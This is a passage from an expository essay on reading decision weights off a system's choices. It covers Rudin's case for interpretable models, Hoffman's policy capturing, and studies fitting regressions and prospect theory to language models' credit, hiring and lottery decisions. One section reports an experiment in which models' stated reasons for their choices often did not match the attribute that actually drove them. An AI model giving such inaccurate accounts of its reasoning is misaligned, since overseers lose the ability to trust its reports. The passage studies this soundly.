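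*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that if one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which is about neural networks, warns that the same person may also get inconsistent decisions over time when an organisation retrains or replaces its model.

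Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the scorecards assigns him. On the test data, this left 31% of reoffenders unflagged, compared with 17% for their basic scorecards, but wrongly flagged only 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43%. Each score would still come from a single readable scorecard, but the reasons given to two inmates might come from different scorecards.

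### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can read instead of deploying an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Her main objection is that after-the-fact explanations must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, the organisation would not need the opaque one. If it matches only 90% of the opaque model's decisions, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, without anyone knowing which ones.

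Even a copy that predicts very well may use different inputs from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, and that the pattern came from race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's evidence supported a summary of how the scores varied, but it drew a conclusion about how COMPAS computes them.

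Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of applicants' finances. Greater accuracy is the usual defence of opaque models. On data from Broward County in Florida, a three-rule model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones, and one she had helped build won a prize.

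She attributes some of the bad reputation of scorecards to the practice of making them by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression, which tends to give poor results. Her group's software instead searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for every input used. In a version that measures error as the share of cases misclassified, a penalty of 0.01 means that the software adds an input only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but recent algorithms can often finish it in minutes.

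Rudin also uses the Rashomon effect to argue for simple models. If many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. In her 2025 paper, she adds that this should happen mainly when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can turn out differently, as with loan repayment and reoffending. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate in tasks without this noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

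### Replies to Rudin

Breiman had argued that accuracy generally requires complexity. On his test data, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, usually beat single trees by a wide margin. His results partly fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and clear-cut problems. Random forests cut the error rate for recognising letters from 12.4% to 3.4%, but for predicting diabetes only from 25.3% to 24.2%. On breast cancer, though, they halved the error rate, from 5.9% to 2.9%. Rudin replies that the single trees came from a 1984 method that didn't search for the best tree, and that modern software can find much better ones.

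She concedes that plain linear models are often too simple. A linear model has to raise or lower someone's risk by the same amount for every year of age, and she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where that is appropriate. She prefers generalised additive models, which replace each coefficient with a curve and add up the results. Weld and Bansal agree that linear models often have poor accuracy, and report that additive models with some paired inputs can compete with neural networks when the number of inputs is moderate. With an additive model that left out the paired inputs, a bank could still rank its reasons by comparing heights on each curve, but it could no longer quote a single weight for debt.

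Credit scoring is one of the better fields for Rudin's argument. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit models at Fair Isaac (now FICO). He found that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) accepts that interpretable models remain competitive in credit scoring, but objects that lenders give up predictive value if they use only those models. Even a small gain could be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

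A Rashomon set large enough to contain one readable model may well contain dozens, each with its own list of reasons. Rudin acknowledges this instability but doesn't consider it necessarily bad, because it gives experts more freedom to choose a model that makes sense to them. But a bank answering to a court would have to justify its choice of model, and it couldn't cite accuracy if the alternatives were just as accurate.

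Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Under the ban, a regulator would have to define equal performance, which Singh and Castillo's results suggest could be contentious. They compared their basic scorecards with boosted trees, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. The scorecards were correct for 64.6% of people and the trees for 63.6%. When the researchers gave equal weight to reoffenders and non-reoffenders, the trees scored 70.7% and the scorecards 70.0%.

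## Estimating decision weights from a system's choices

If the bank decides with a neural network, or buys its scores from a supplier that won't disclose the formula, nobody at the bank can look up the decision weights. An analyst can still estimate them from outside. She writes applications that differ in income, debt and missed payments, submits them and records each decision. She then fits a regression that predicts the decisions from the attributes, and checks it on applications that she kept out of the fitting. The coefficients are her estimates of the decision weights. (Economists do something similar with other formulas to estimate psychological quantities such as loss aversion.)

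Psychologists developed this procedure, which they call policy capturing, to study human experts. They ran into most of the problems that analysts now have with AI systems, and they were already arguing more than sixty years ago about what the weights mean.

### Hoffman's judges

Hoffman wanted to describe how clinicians turn test scores, symptoms and personal histories into a judgment. He began by restricting what they could see. Every judge received the same kinds of information about every person, in numbers or categories, so any consistent pattern in the judgments had to come from that information. He then described each judgment $J$ as a weighted sum of the pieces of information $X_1$ to $X_k$, which psychologists call cues:

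$$
J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k
$$

Regression finds the weights that make the formula's output match the judge's judgments as closely as possible. The multiple correlation, $R$, measures how close the match is, with 1 being a perfect match.

Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The formula's predictions correlated 0.948 with the ratings of Judge 15 and 0.829 with those of Judge 18. On profiles not used in the fitting, the correlations were 0.937 and 0.837.

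How good these figures are depends on how consistent the judges were, since no formula can predict random variation. Both judges rated the same profiles again several days later, and the correlations between each judge's two sets of ratings were 0.876 and 0.836. After Hoffman adjusted for this inconsistency, the weighted sum predicted Judge 15's ratings almost perfectly but did not explain about 18% of the variation in Judge 18's.

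He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by how much each mattered to them. Judge 18's points agreed well with the estimated weights. Judge 15's were further off, especially on three cues, even though the formula predicted this judge better. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists possible causes of such a gap: the judge may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or have attributes in mind that differ from the cues the analyst measured. Inconsistency is probably not the main cause here, because Judge 15 was the more consistent of the two.

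Another participant, Psychologist D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained at length how D looked for overall patterns in them. For a high rating, at least two of three particular scales had to be high, and one pair of scales counted only if both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula to match this account, multiplying some pairs of scales together and giving less weight to scores near the average. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while those from a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated 0.91.

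Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, though he admitted that he was arguing from a sample of one. But his formula was only one way of translating D's description into mathematics, and a better translation might have beaten the weighted sum. The result shows that D's complexity, if it existed, wasn't needed to predict the ratings, but not that D was adding up scores.

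### Correlated cues

Correlated inputs, such as the bank's records of missed card payments and utility bills, make the coefficients of a deployed formula hard to interpret. The problem is worse when someone infers the weights from decisions, because a cue can get a large weight even if the judge never saw it.

Hoffman gives an example with two cues. The first correlates 0.400 with the judgments, the second doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. If $r_{01}$ and $r_{02}$ are the cues' correlations with the judgments and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other, the regression coefficients are

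$$
\beta_1 = \frac{r_{01} - r_{02}r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2} = 0.800, \qquad
\beta_2 = \frac{r_{02} - r_{01}r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2} = -0.566
$$

The second cue is a suppressor. It gets a substantial negative weight because it accounts for a part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgments. The calculation uses only the three correlations, so the weight would still be −0.566 if the judge had no access to the second cue.

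A regression can easily give weight to a figure that the decision-maker never used. Suppose a loan officer rates applicants by their own savings, which appear on a page the analyst doesn't have. The analyst has each applicant's bank balance and how much of it is borrowed. Savings equal the balance minus the borrowed money, so the regression gives borrowed money a negative weight, although the officer never looked at that figure.

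To deal with suppressors, Hoffman proposed relative weights. Each one multiplies a cue's coefficient by its correlation with the judgments and divides the result by $R^2$:

$$
w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_{0i}}{R^2}
$$

The relative weights always add up to 1. In the example $R^2$ is 0.32, so the first cue gets (0.800 × 0.400) / 0.32 = 1 and the second gets 0. These weights fit a loan officer who never saw the second cue. But an officer who subtracts the borrowed amount from the balance could produce the same three correlations, so no formula applied to them can tell the two officers apart. Her relative weight for borrowed money would also be 0, even though she would rate an applicant lower if more of the same balance were borrowed.

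It is better to prevent the correlation by designing the cases so that the cues vary independently. If all variables are standardised, each coefficient then equals the cue's correlation with the judgments, and both kinds of weight rank the cues in the same order. This used to be difficult because people tire of rating invented cases, but software can rate huge numbers of them.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated the decision weights of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model in use at the European freelance marketplace they studied. They used a full factorial design, which includes every possible combination of the chosen attribute values. The design produced 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 project descriptions, or 172,800 pairs. The model scored each pair three times for how likely the freelancer was to be hired, and the three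 scores differed for only 2.48% of pairs.

A weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in the average scores. The largest penalties fell on freelancers with too little experience or no history on the platform. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the model behaves "as if" it applied a weighted sum, and state that they do not assume it does so internally.

Real candidates' attributes are correlated, so some of the invented profiles are unlike any the system will see in use, and the estimated weights might not hold for typical candidates. The weights could also depend on the wording of the question, since the model may weigh attributes differently when asked for a hiring probability than when asked how good the candidate is.

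Average weights can also hide differences between groups of people. In the hiring experiment, gender and ethnicity had very little weight on average, but signals of competence counted differently for different demographic groups. Similarly, if a bank's network gave missed payments more weight in some neighbourhoods than in others, a regression with a single weight for missed payments would estimate only the average and would not show the difference.

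### Why perfect prediction would not reveal the process

Suppose the analyst does everything right and her formula predicts every decision. Hoffman argued that she still would not have discovered the judge's mental process, because different formulas can predict equally well. He compared these two:

$$
J = X + Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = \sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}
$$

The expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$, so he treated the two formulas as making identical predictions, although one only adds and the other also squares, multiplies and takes a root. They agree only when $X+Y$ is not negative. If $X$ is −2 and $Y$ is −1, the first formula gives −3 and the second gives 3. This doesn't matter for test scores that never fall below zero, but it would for standardised scores, where anything below average is negative. His general point holds despite this slip, because a judge could arrive at the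 same sum in many ways.

The two toy lenders, System A with its points and System B with its sequence of checks, show what this does to decision weights. If an analyst codes approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and fits a linear regression to System A's decisions on the four kinds of applicant, she gets

$$
\text{prediction} = 0.75 - 0.5\,\text{missed payment} - 0.5\,\text{high debts}
$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, this formula reproduces all four decisions. But System B and the version of A that deducts three points for a missed payment make the same decisions, so they get the same formula. In all three cases the analyst would report that missed payments and debts count equally, which is true only of the original System A.

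Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe this situation. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so their chemical formula can't be used to tell them apart. Similarly, a formula can match a judge's judgments without showing how accurately it represents the process that produced them.

This didn't trouble him, because he held that a scientific model need not resemble anything inside the person as long as it predicts well and leads to testable ideas. That position is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to forecast judgments, but much less useful to a lender that has to tell a court which procedure it actually applied to an applicant's data.

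Later researchers were more cautious about what the formulas explain. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, wrote that others had used the formulas, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues, but that few people disputed the formulas' power to predict. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, took "paramorphic" to mean that judges do not compute a weighted average. This goes further than Hoffman, who said only that the formula left open whether they do.

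### How loosely good prediction fixes the weights

Goldberg tested whether these formulas could replace the experts. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. He fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. When he compared the clinicians' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. The advantage was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

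He attributed this to the formula's consistency. A clinician gets bored, tired or ill and rates identical patients differently, whereas the formula applies the clinician's average policy every time. This helps with diagnosis but is a drawback for accountability. If a loan officer rejected an application because she was tired, anyone using the formula to explain the rejection will find some other reason, because the formula averages out her tiredness.

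To test whether the formulas succeeded because the regressions had found each expert's true weights, Dawes and an earlier collaborator gave the cues random weights. They standardised the cues and gave each weight the right sign, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They chose the sizes at random, drawing 10,000 sets of weights for each study. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the true outcomes.

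| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' first-year grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
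| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the weights estimated from the experts, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes describes the best weights as lying on a "flat maximum", meaning that moderate changes to them hardly affect the predictions.

The ellipses make it especially hard to infer a process from a good fit. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, but a simple sum of the three attributes correlated 0.97 with that value.

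These studies are about predicting outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies when the bank's analyst predicts the network's decisions. Dawes notes that $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate 0.80 when the attributes $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated. If both attributes follow a bell curve and a bank approves the better half of its applicants, the two formulas agree on about 80% of decisions. Equal weights would agree with either formula on about 90%. So an analyst whose formula matches 90% of a network's decisions might have given two attributes equal weight when the decisions really depend twice as much on one of them. She can learn more from the applicants on whom rival sets of weights disagree than from her overall accuracy.

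How the analyst codes the attributes also affects the result. Dawes recounts a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the formulas fitted to their judgments were right about 72%, which made the study the one published exception to the finding that formulas beat the judges they are fitted to. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When another researcher rescaled those ratios and refitted the formulas to the same judgments, 72% of the formulas beat their officers.

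### Language models as judges

Recent studies that apply the method to language models show that a system's choices can be very predictable without being accurate. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had five language models classify applicants from a German credit dataset as good or bad risks, using 20 attributes such as credit history, age and the length of the loan. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers. Given one applicant the model had rated good and one it had rated bad, the regression correctly distinguished them 91% to 94% of the time. But the models agreed with the dataset's own ratings on only 44% to 54% of applicants, in a sample where half were good risks.

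The models also had very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet both were right about half the time. Weller and Barkett could use the fitted weights to measure how far each model relied on sensitive attributes, such as being a foreign worker. They call the weights a proxy for the decision process, which seems right, since they estimated the weights entirely from the models' answers.

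Decision weights estimated for one model don't carry over to its successor. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated them for language models that grade other models' answers. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. A bank that updates its model would have to estimate the weights again.

### Freedman and Toni's experiment

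Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted weights to each model's choices and also asked the model which attribute had mattered most. They compared its answer with the fitted weights, then altered the problems to test which was the better guide to its choices.

Each problem offered two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on all four. In the drugs version, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years. The other versions were about public policies and software. The researchers used 400 problems to fit the formula and 100 to test it. They presented each problem in four ways, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the options, and sampled three answers each time. They tested eight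 settings: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

For each setting and version, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

$$
\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{f} \beta_f\, d_f
$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, and $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute $f$. The levels are coded as −1, 0 and 1, so $d_f$ ranges from −2 to 2. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice. The researchers use the term "revealed driver" for the attribute that contributes most to the option the formula predicts.

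The driver need not be the attribute with the largest weight. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and durability, one level worse on adherence and two levels worse on safety. The contributions are +1.2, +0.5, −0.4 and −1.8, which sum to −0.5. The formula gives a 62% chance that the model will choose drug B, and the driver is safety.

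On the test problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices with the estimated weights and 69.2% with the same weight for every attribute. Estimating the weights therefore improved prediction in this experiment.

| Version | Choices the fitted formula predicted | Choices equal weights predicted | Named attribute matched the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 57.4% |
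| Policy | 83.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 69.2% | 61.0% |

As with the human judges, the models' inconsistency limits how well any formula can predict their choices. A typical pair of the twelve answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. The formula matched the most common of the twelve choices in 87% of problems.

The models' stated reasons agreed with the formula much less often. The attribute that a model named as most important was the driver 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. The same model did no better (61.3%) when asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

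Some of the mismatches in the other 39% of cases arose because the formula predicted the wrong choice, so they are not evidence that the models misreported their reasons. The driver always supports the option that the formula predicts. In the fifth of cases where the model chose the other option, it would presumably name an attribute that favoured its actual choice, so a mismatch was almost inevitable. If the named attribute never matched in those cases, it matched in about 76% of the rest.

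Near-ties between attributes explain some of the remaining mismatches. Freedman and Toni redefined the driver as the attribute that most supported the model's actual choice, then sorted the cases by its lead over the second-strongest attribute. The model named a different attribute in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the narrowest leads and 11.0% in the quarter with the widest, where mismatches are harder to attribute to near-ties.

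Extended reasoning raised the agreement for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen in all three versions, and lowered it for Ministral in all three. But the formula also predicted Ministral's choices less well with reasoning on, so the lower agreement may not mean that Ministral's stated reasons became less accurate.

The models did not name attributes arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or label border thickness, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. It was the driver under the formula slightly more often, in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases.

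The occlusion tests then asked whether the driver or the stated reason had more influence on the choice. In one kind of test, the researchers deleted an attribute from the problem. In the other, they set it to medium for both options. They did this in three settings and looked at the 314 cases in which the model had named something other than the driver. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and deleting the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. When they set attributes to medium instead, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. So when the two disagreed, the formula was usually the better guide to what would change the decision, although the stated reason was often influential too. (Other researchers have trained models to report their weights more accurately.)

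### Which claims the fitted weights support

These results support a summary claim, that a formula with a few weights predicts what the models will choose in problems of this kind. Freedman and Toni warn that their problems are artificial and always offer two options. They repeated the test with hospital cybersecurity plans that had six attributes, and the formula predicted 84.7% of one model's choices and 89.0% of another's. That is encouraging, but loan applications contain free text, missing entries and dozens of fields, so decisions about them may be much harder to summarise. Even if a formula predicted 80% of those decisions, it would be wrong about one applicant in five.

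The occlusion tests can show which inputs affect a choice, which ordinary accuracy can't. If a researcher deletes only the safety ratings and the choice reliably changes, the ratings must have been affecting it. This is useful evidence for a lender that has to list the factors it considered, because it can show that debt, for example, was one of them. However, unlike ablation, which changes the network, occlusion changes only the case, so it can't identify the step at which debt had its effect or show that the network computes a sum.

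Freedman and Toni fitted two other formulas to the same choices. One gave separate weights to small and large advantages, and the other was close to a lookup table, with an entry for each combination of advantages. All three predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of choices, so the weighted sum's accuracy is no reason to think that the models work that way. The lookup table and the weighted sum also gave different drivers in about 7% of cases. A lender's stated reasons would likewise change in some cases if its analyst switched formulas. Freedman and Toni therefore say that the models behave "as if" they had priorities among the attributes, and call their formula a reconstruction that gives no direct access to the truth.

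It is also much harder to show from decisions that a system did not use something. As with ablation, an occlusion test that measures only the final decision would miss the debts that System A counts against an applicant who also has a missed payment.

None of this evidence bears on human-likeness, since the same regression can fit a loan officer, a language model or a lookup table.

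## Estimating risk attitudes, goals and beliefs from choices

A decision weight shows how strongly debt or missed payments affect a decision, but not why. An auditor might want to know whether a lending system is too cautious about losses, overestimates the risk of default or pursues the wrong goal. Economists and computer scientists try to answer such questions by fitting decision models whose parameters have names like "loss aversion", "optimism" and "reward". These names can make a summary of the system's choices sound like a claim about a mind. The analyst has only those choices to work from, and very different parameter values often predict the same choices.

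### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually zero. A common version converts a gain or loss $x$ into a subjective value $v(x)$, and a probability $p$ into a weight $w(p)$:

$$
v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -L\,(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}
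\qquad
w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}
$$

The parameter $\sigma$ measures risk preference. When it is below 1, each extra pound of gain matters less than the one before, so a sure gain looks better than a gamble with the same average. $L$ measures loss aversion, and a value above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains. $\gamma$ controls probability weighting. When it is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

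In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) take their human benchmark from an earlier study, with $\sigma$ = 0.67, $L$ = 2.63 and $\gamma$ = 0.685. With these values, a person would treat a 10% chance as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 77%, and would risk losing £100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least about £423.

The value of a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing, is $u = w(p)\,v(x)$. People and language models don't always choose the option with the higher value, so many analysts add a fourth parameter, $B$, for consistency:

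$$
P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-B\,[u(A) - u(B')]}}
$$

Here $B'$ is the other option. When $B$ is close to zero, the choice is nearly random, and when $B$ is very large, the person almost always chooses the option with the higher value.

### Checking the fit before reading the parameters

Fitting software returns a value for loss aversion even when the formula describes the choices badly. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore checked the fit before they interpreted any parameter. They gave seven language models lottery choices from an established economics experiment, each with a safer and a riskier option. They asked every question repeatedly, recorded how often each model took the safer option, and estimated the values of the three parameters that made those choices most probable.

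They then applied two tests. One was the average gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices, and they counted a gap above 0.20 as an unreliable fit. The other was McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which compares the formula with coin-tossing:

$$
R^2_{\text{McFadden}} = 1 - \frac{\ln(\text{likelihood under prospect theory})}{\ln(\text{likelihood under coin-tossing})}
$$

They took a value below 0.10 to mean that prospect theory explained too little to be useful. The two tests catch different problems. If a model chooses at random, a formula that always predicts 50% will have almost no error but will be no better than a coin toss.

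| Model | Loss aversion ($L$) | Average error | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 | Failed both tests |
| Mistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Passed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Passed |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 | Failed both tests |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.213 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Passed |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Passed |
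| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Passed |

Qwen2.5-14B's choices didn't follow the formula, so its loss aversion estimate of 1.909 isn't reliable. That estimate was the closest of the seven models' to the human benchmark, so an analyst who looked at the parameters without first checking whether the choices followed the formula might have called the model the most human-like.

Passing the tests doesn't make a parameter meaningful either. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest error, yet its loss aversion was 0.01, which would mean losses barely affected its choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat such extreme values as signs of irregular choices. Among the five models that passed, loss aversion ranged from 0.01 to 4, while risk preference mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

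Their formula also had no consistency parameter, which amounts to fixing $B$ at 1 for every model. If one model chose more consistently than another, only the remaining parameters, including loss aversion, could account for the difference.

The estimates also depend on how the researchers posed the question. They told GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values, so the parameters describe these models under that restriction. In another part of the study, they estimated which numerical probability each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the numbers with those phrases. This made the choices less consistent and changed the parameters. Loan files often describe risks in words, so an estimate from numerical lotteries might not apply to them.

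### Telling loss aversion from consistency

An analyst who adds a consistency parameter needs choices that can separate it from loss aversion, and some sets of choices can't. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated both parameters by fitting a version of prospect theory to the choices of 747 people and four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. Loss aversion fell from the oldest model to the newest, and consistency rose. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but it was less loss-averse and more consistent.

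Imagine software that manages a bank's bad debts. It can sell a debt now at a sure loss of 10, in thousands of pounds, or keep it and face a 50% chance of losing 25 and a 50% chance of losing nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value of a loss be $-L|x|$ and leave probabilities undistorted. The sure loss is worth $-10L$ and the gamble is worth $-12.5L$, so the software sells with probability

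$$
P(\text{sell}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.5\,B L}}
$$

With $L$ = 2 and $B$ = 0.2, the exponent is −1 and the software sells 73% of the time. The result is the same with $L$ = 1 and $B$ = 0.4. Software that weights losses twice as much as gains therefore behaves exactly like software that weights them equally but chooses more consistently.

Other debts would not help separate $B$ from $L$, because $L$ multiplies the value of every loss and so appears only in the product $BL$. Even an infinite and exhaustive sample of losses, the standard that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses for identifiability, would fix the product at 0.4 and leave $L$ completely undetermined.

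The analyst can avoid this problem by including a gamble with both a gain and a loss. Suppose the software can either do nothing or accept a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 and a 50% chance of losing 10. The gamble is worth $10 - 5L$. With $L$ = 2 and $B$ = 0.2, the gamble is worth zero, so the software accepts it half the time. With $L$ = 1 and $B$ = 0.4, the software accepts it 88% of the time.

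Gambles that involve only gains can also help, because loss aversion doesn't affect them and $B$ can be estimated from them directly. But this works only if the software's choices are equally consistent for gains and losses. Otherwise, apparent loss aversion might just be greater consistency when losses are at stake. An auditor needs to tell the two apart because a bank might need to correct software that gives losses too much weight, but would have little reason to correct software for being consistent.

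### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tried to avoid the problem by dropping loss aversion. They replaced $L$ and $B$ with two consistency parameters, $B_{\text{gain}}$ and $B_{\text{loss}}$, and used the ratio between them as a stand-in for loss aversion. They compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary agent that always chooses the higher expected payoff. They used three pairs of options, each presented once as gains and once as losses, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 versus a certain 3,500.

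The models formed two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff-maximising agent. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, whose answers also changed much more when the researchers swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference.

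Neither group's choices closely resembled those of the human participants. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42.

When the researchers fitted prospect theory to choices with stated probabilities, its predictions correlated at least 0.96 with the actual choices of the three leading reasoning models. The correlation was 0.79 for people and between 0.55 and 0.87 for the leading conversational models. People had a risk preference of 0.87 and a probability weighting of 0.79, much like most of the language models. The main difference was in consistency, where people had 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. (The researchers pooled everyone's answers, so people who each chose firmly but disagreed with one another would also look random.)

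However, when the researchers fitted the standard version, with $L$ and a single $B$, the human risk preference fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and the probability weighting from 0.79 to 0.13. Both versions fitted about equally well, yet the standard one makes the same 360 people look extremely averse to risk rather than almost neutral about it.

Ge and colleagues think the entanglement of $L$ and $B$ probably caused this. But all their options involved either only gains or only losses, and for such options the two versions are the same formula, with $B_{\text{gain}} = B$ and $B_{\text{loss}} = LB$, apart from the limits the researchers placed on each parameter. The choices seem not to have constrained the risk preference tightly, which is unsurprising when six distinct problems have to determine four parameters.

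The estimates also changed with how the probabilities were presented. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-4.1's estimate fell from 205 to 0.01 for gains and rose from 0.01 to 39 for losses. An auditor using stated probabilities would have reported that the model chose almost at random when facing losses, while one using histories would have reported this for gains.

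Ge and colleagues call their parameters a descriptive summary, not a definitive mechanism, and advise readers to rely on the broad comparisons. The difference between reasoning and conversational models appeared in the raw choices and under both formulas, so it is much better supported than any single parameter.

### Inverse decision modelling

Prospect theory deals with single choices, but many decisions take several steps. A lender may ask for more documents before deciding on a loan, and a doctor may order more tests before making a diagnosis. To explain such behaviour, an analyst has to consider what the decision-maker wants and what they expect to learn.

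Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a decision-maker's goals. It takes a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and infers a reward function from it. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent how desirable it is. Most of these methods assume that the decision-maker pursues the reward perfectly or with some random error. If a doctor misjudges the evidence, the estimated reward function will therefore tend to reflect a strange goal instead of the misjudgment.

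Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, propose a more general method. They begin with a planner, $F$, which takes a set of parameters and produces behaviour. The parameters can include the reward, beliefs about how the world works and various biases. The analyst divides them into those she fixes in advance and those she wants to learn. An inverse planner then searches for the learned values that bring the planner's output closest to the observed behaviour:

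$$
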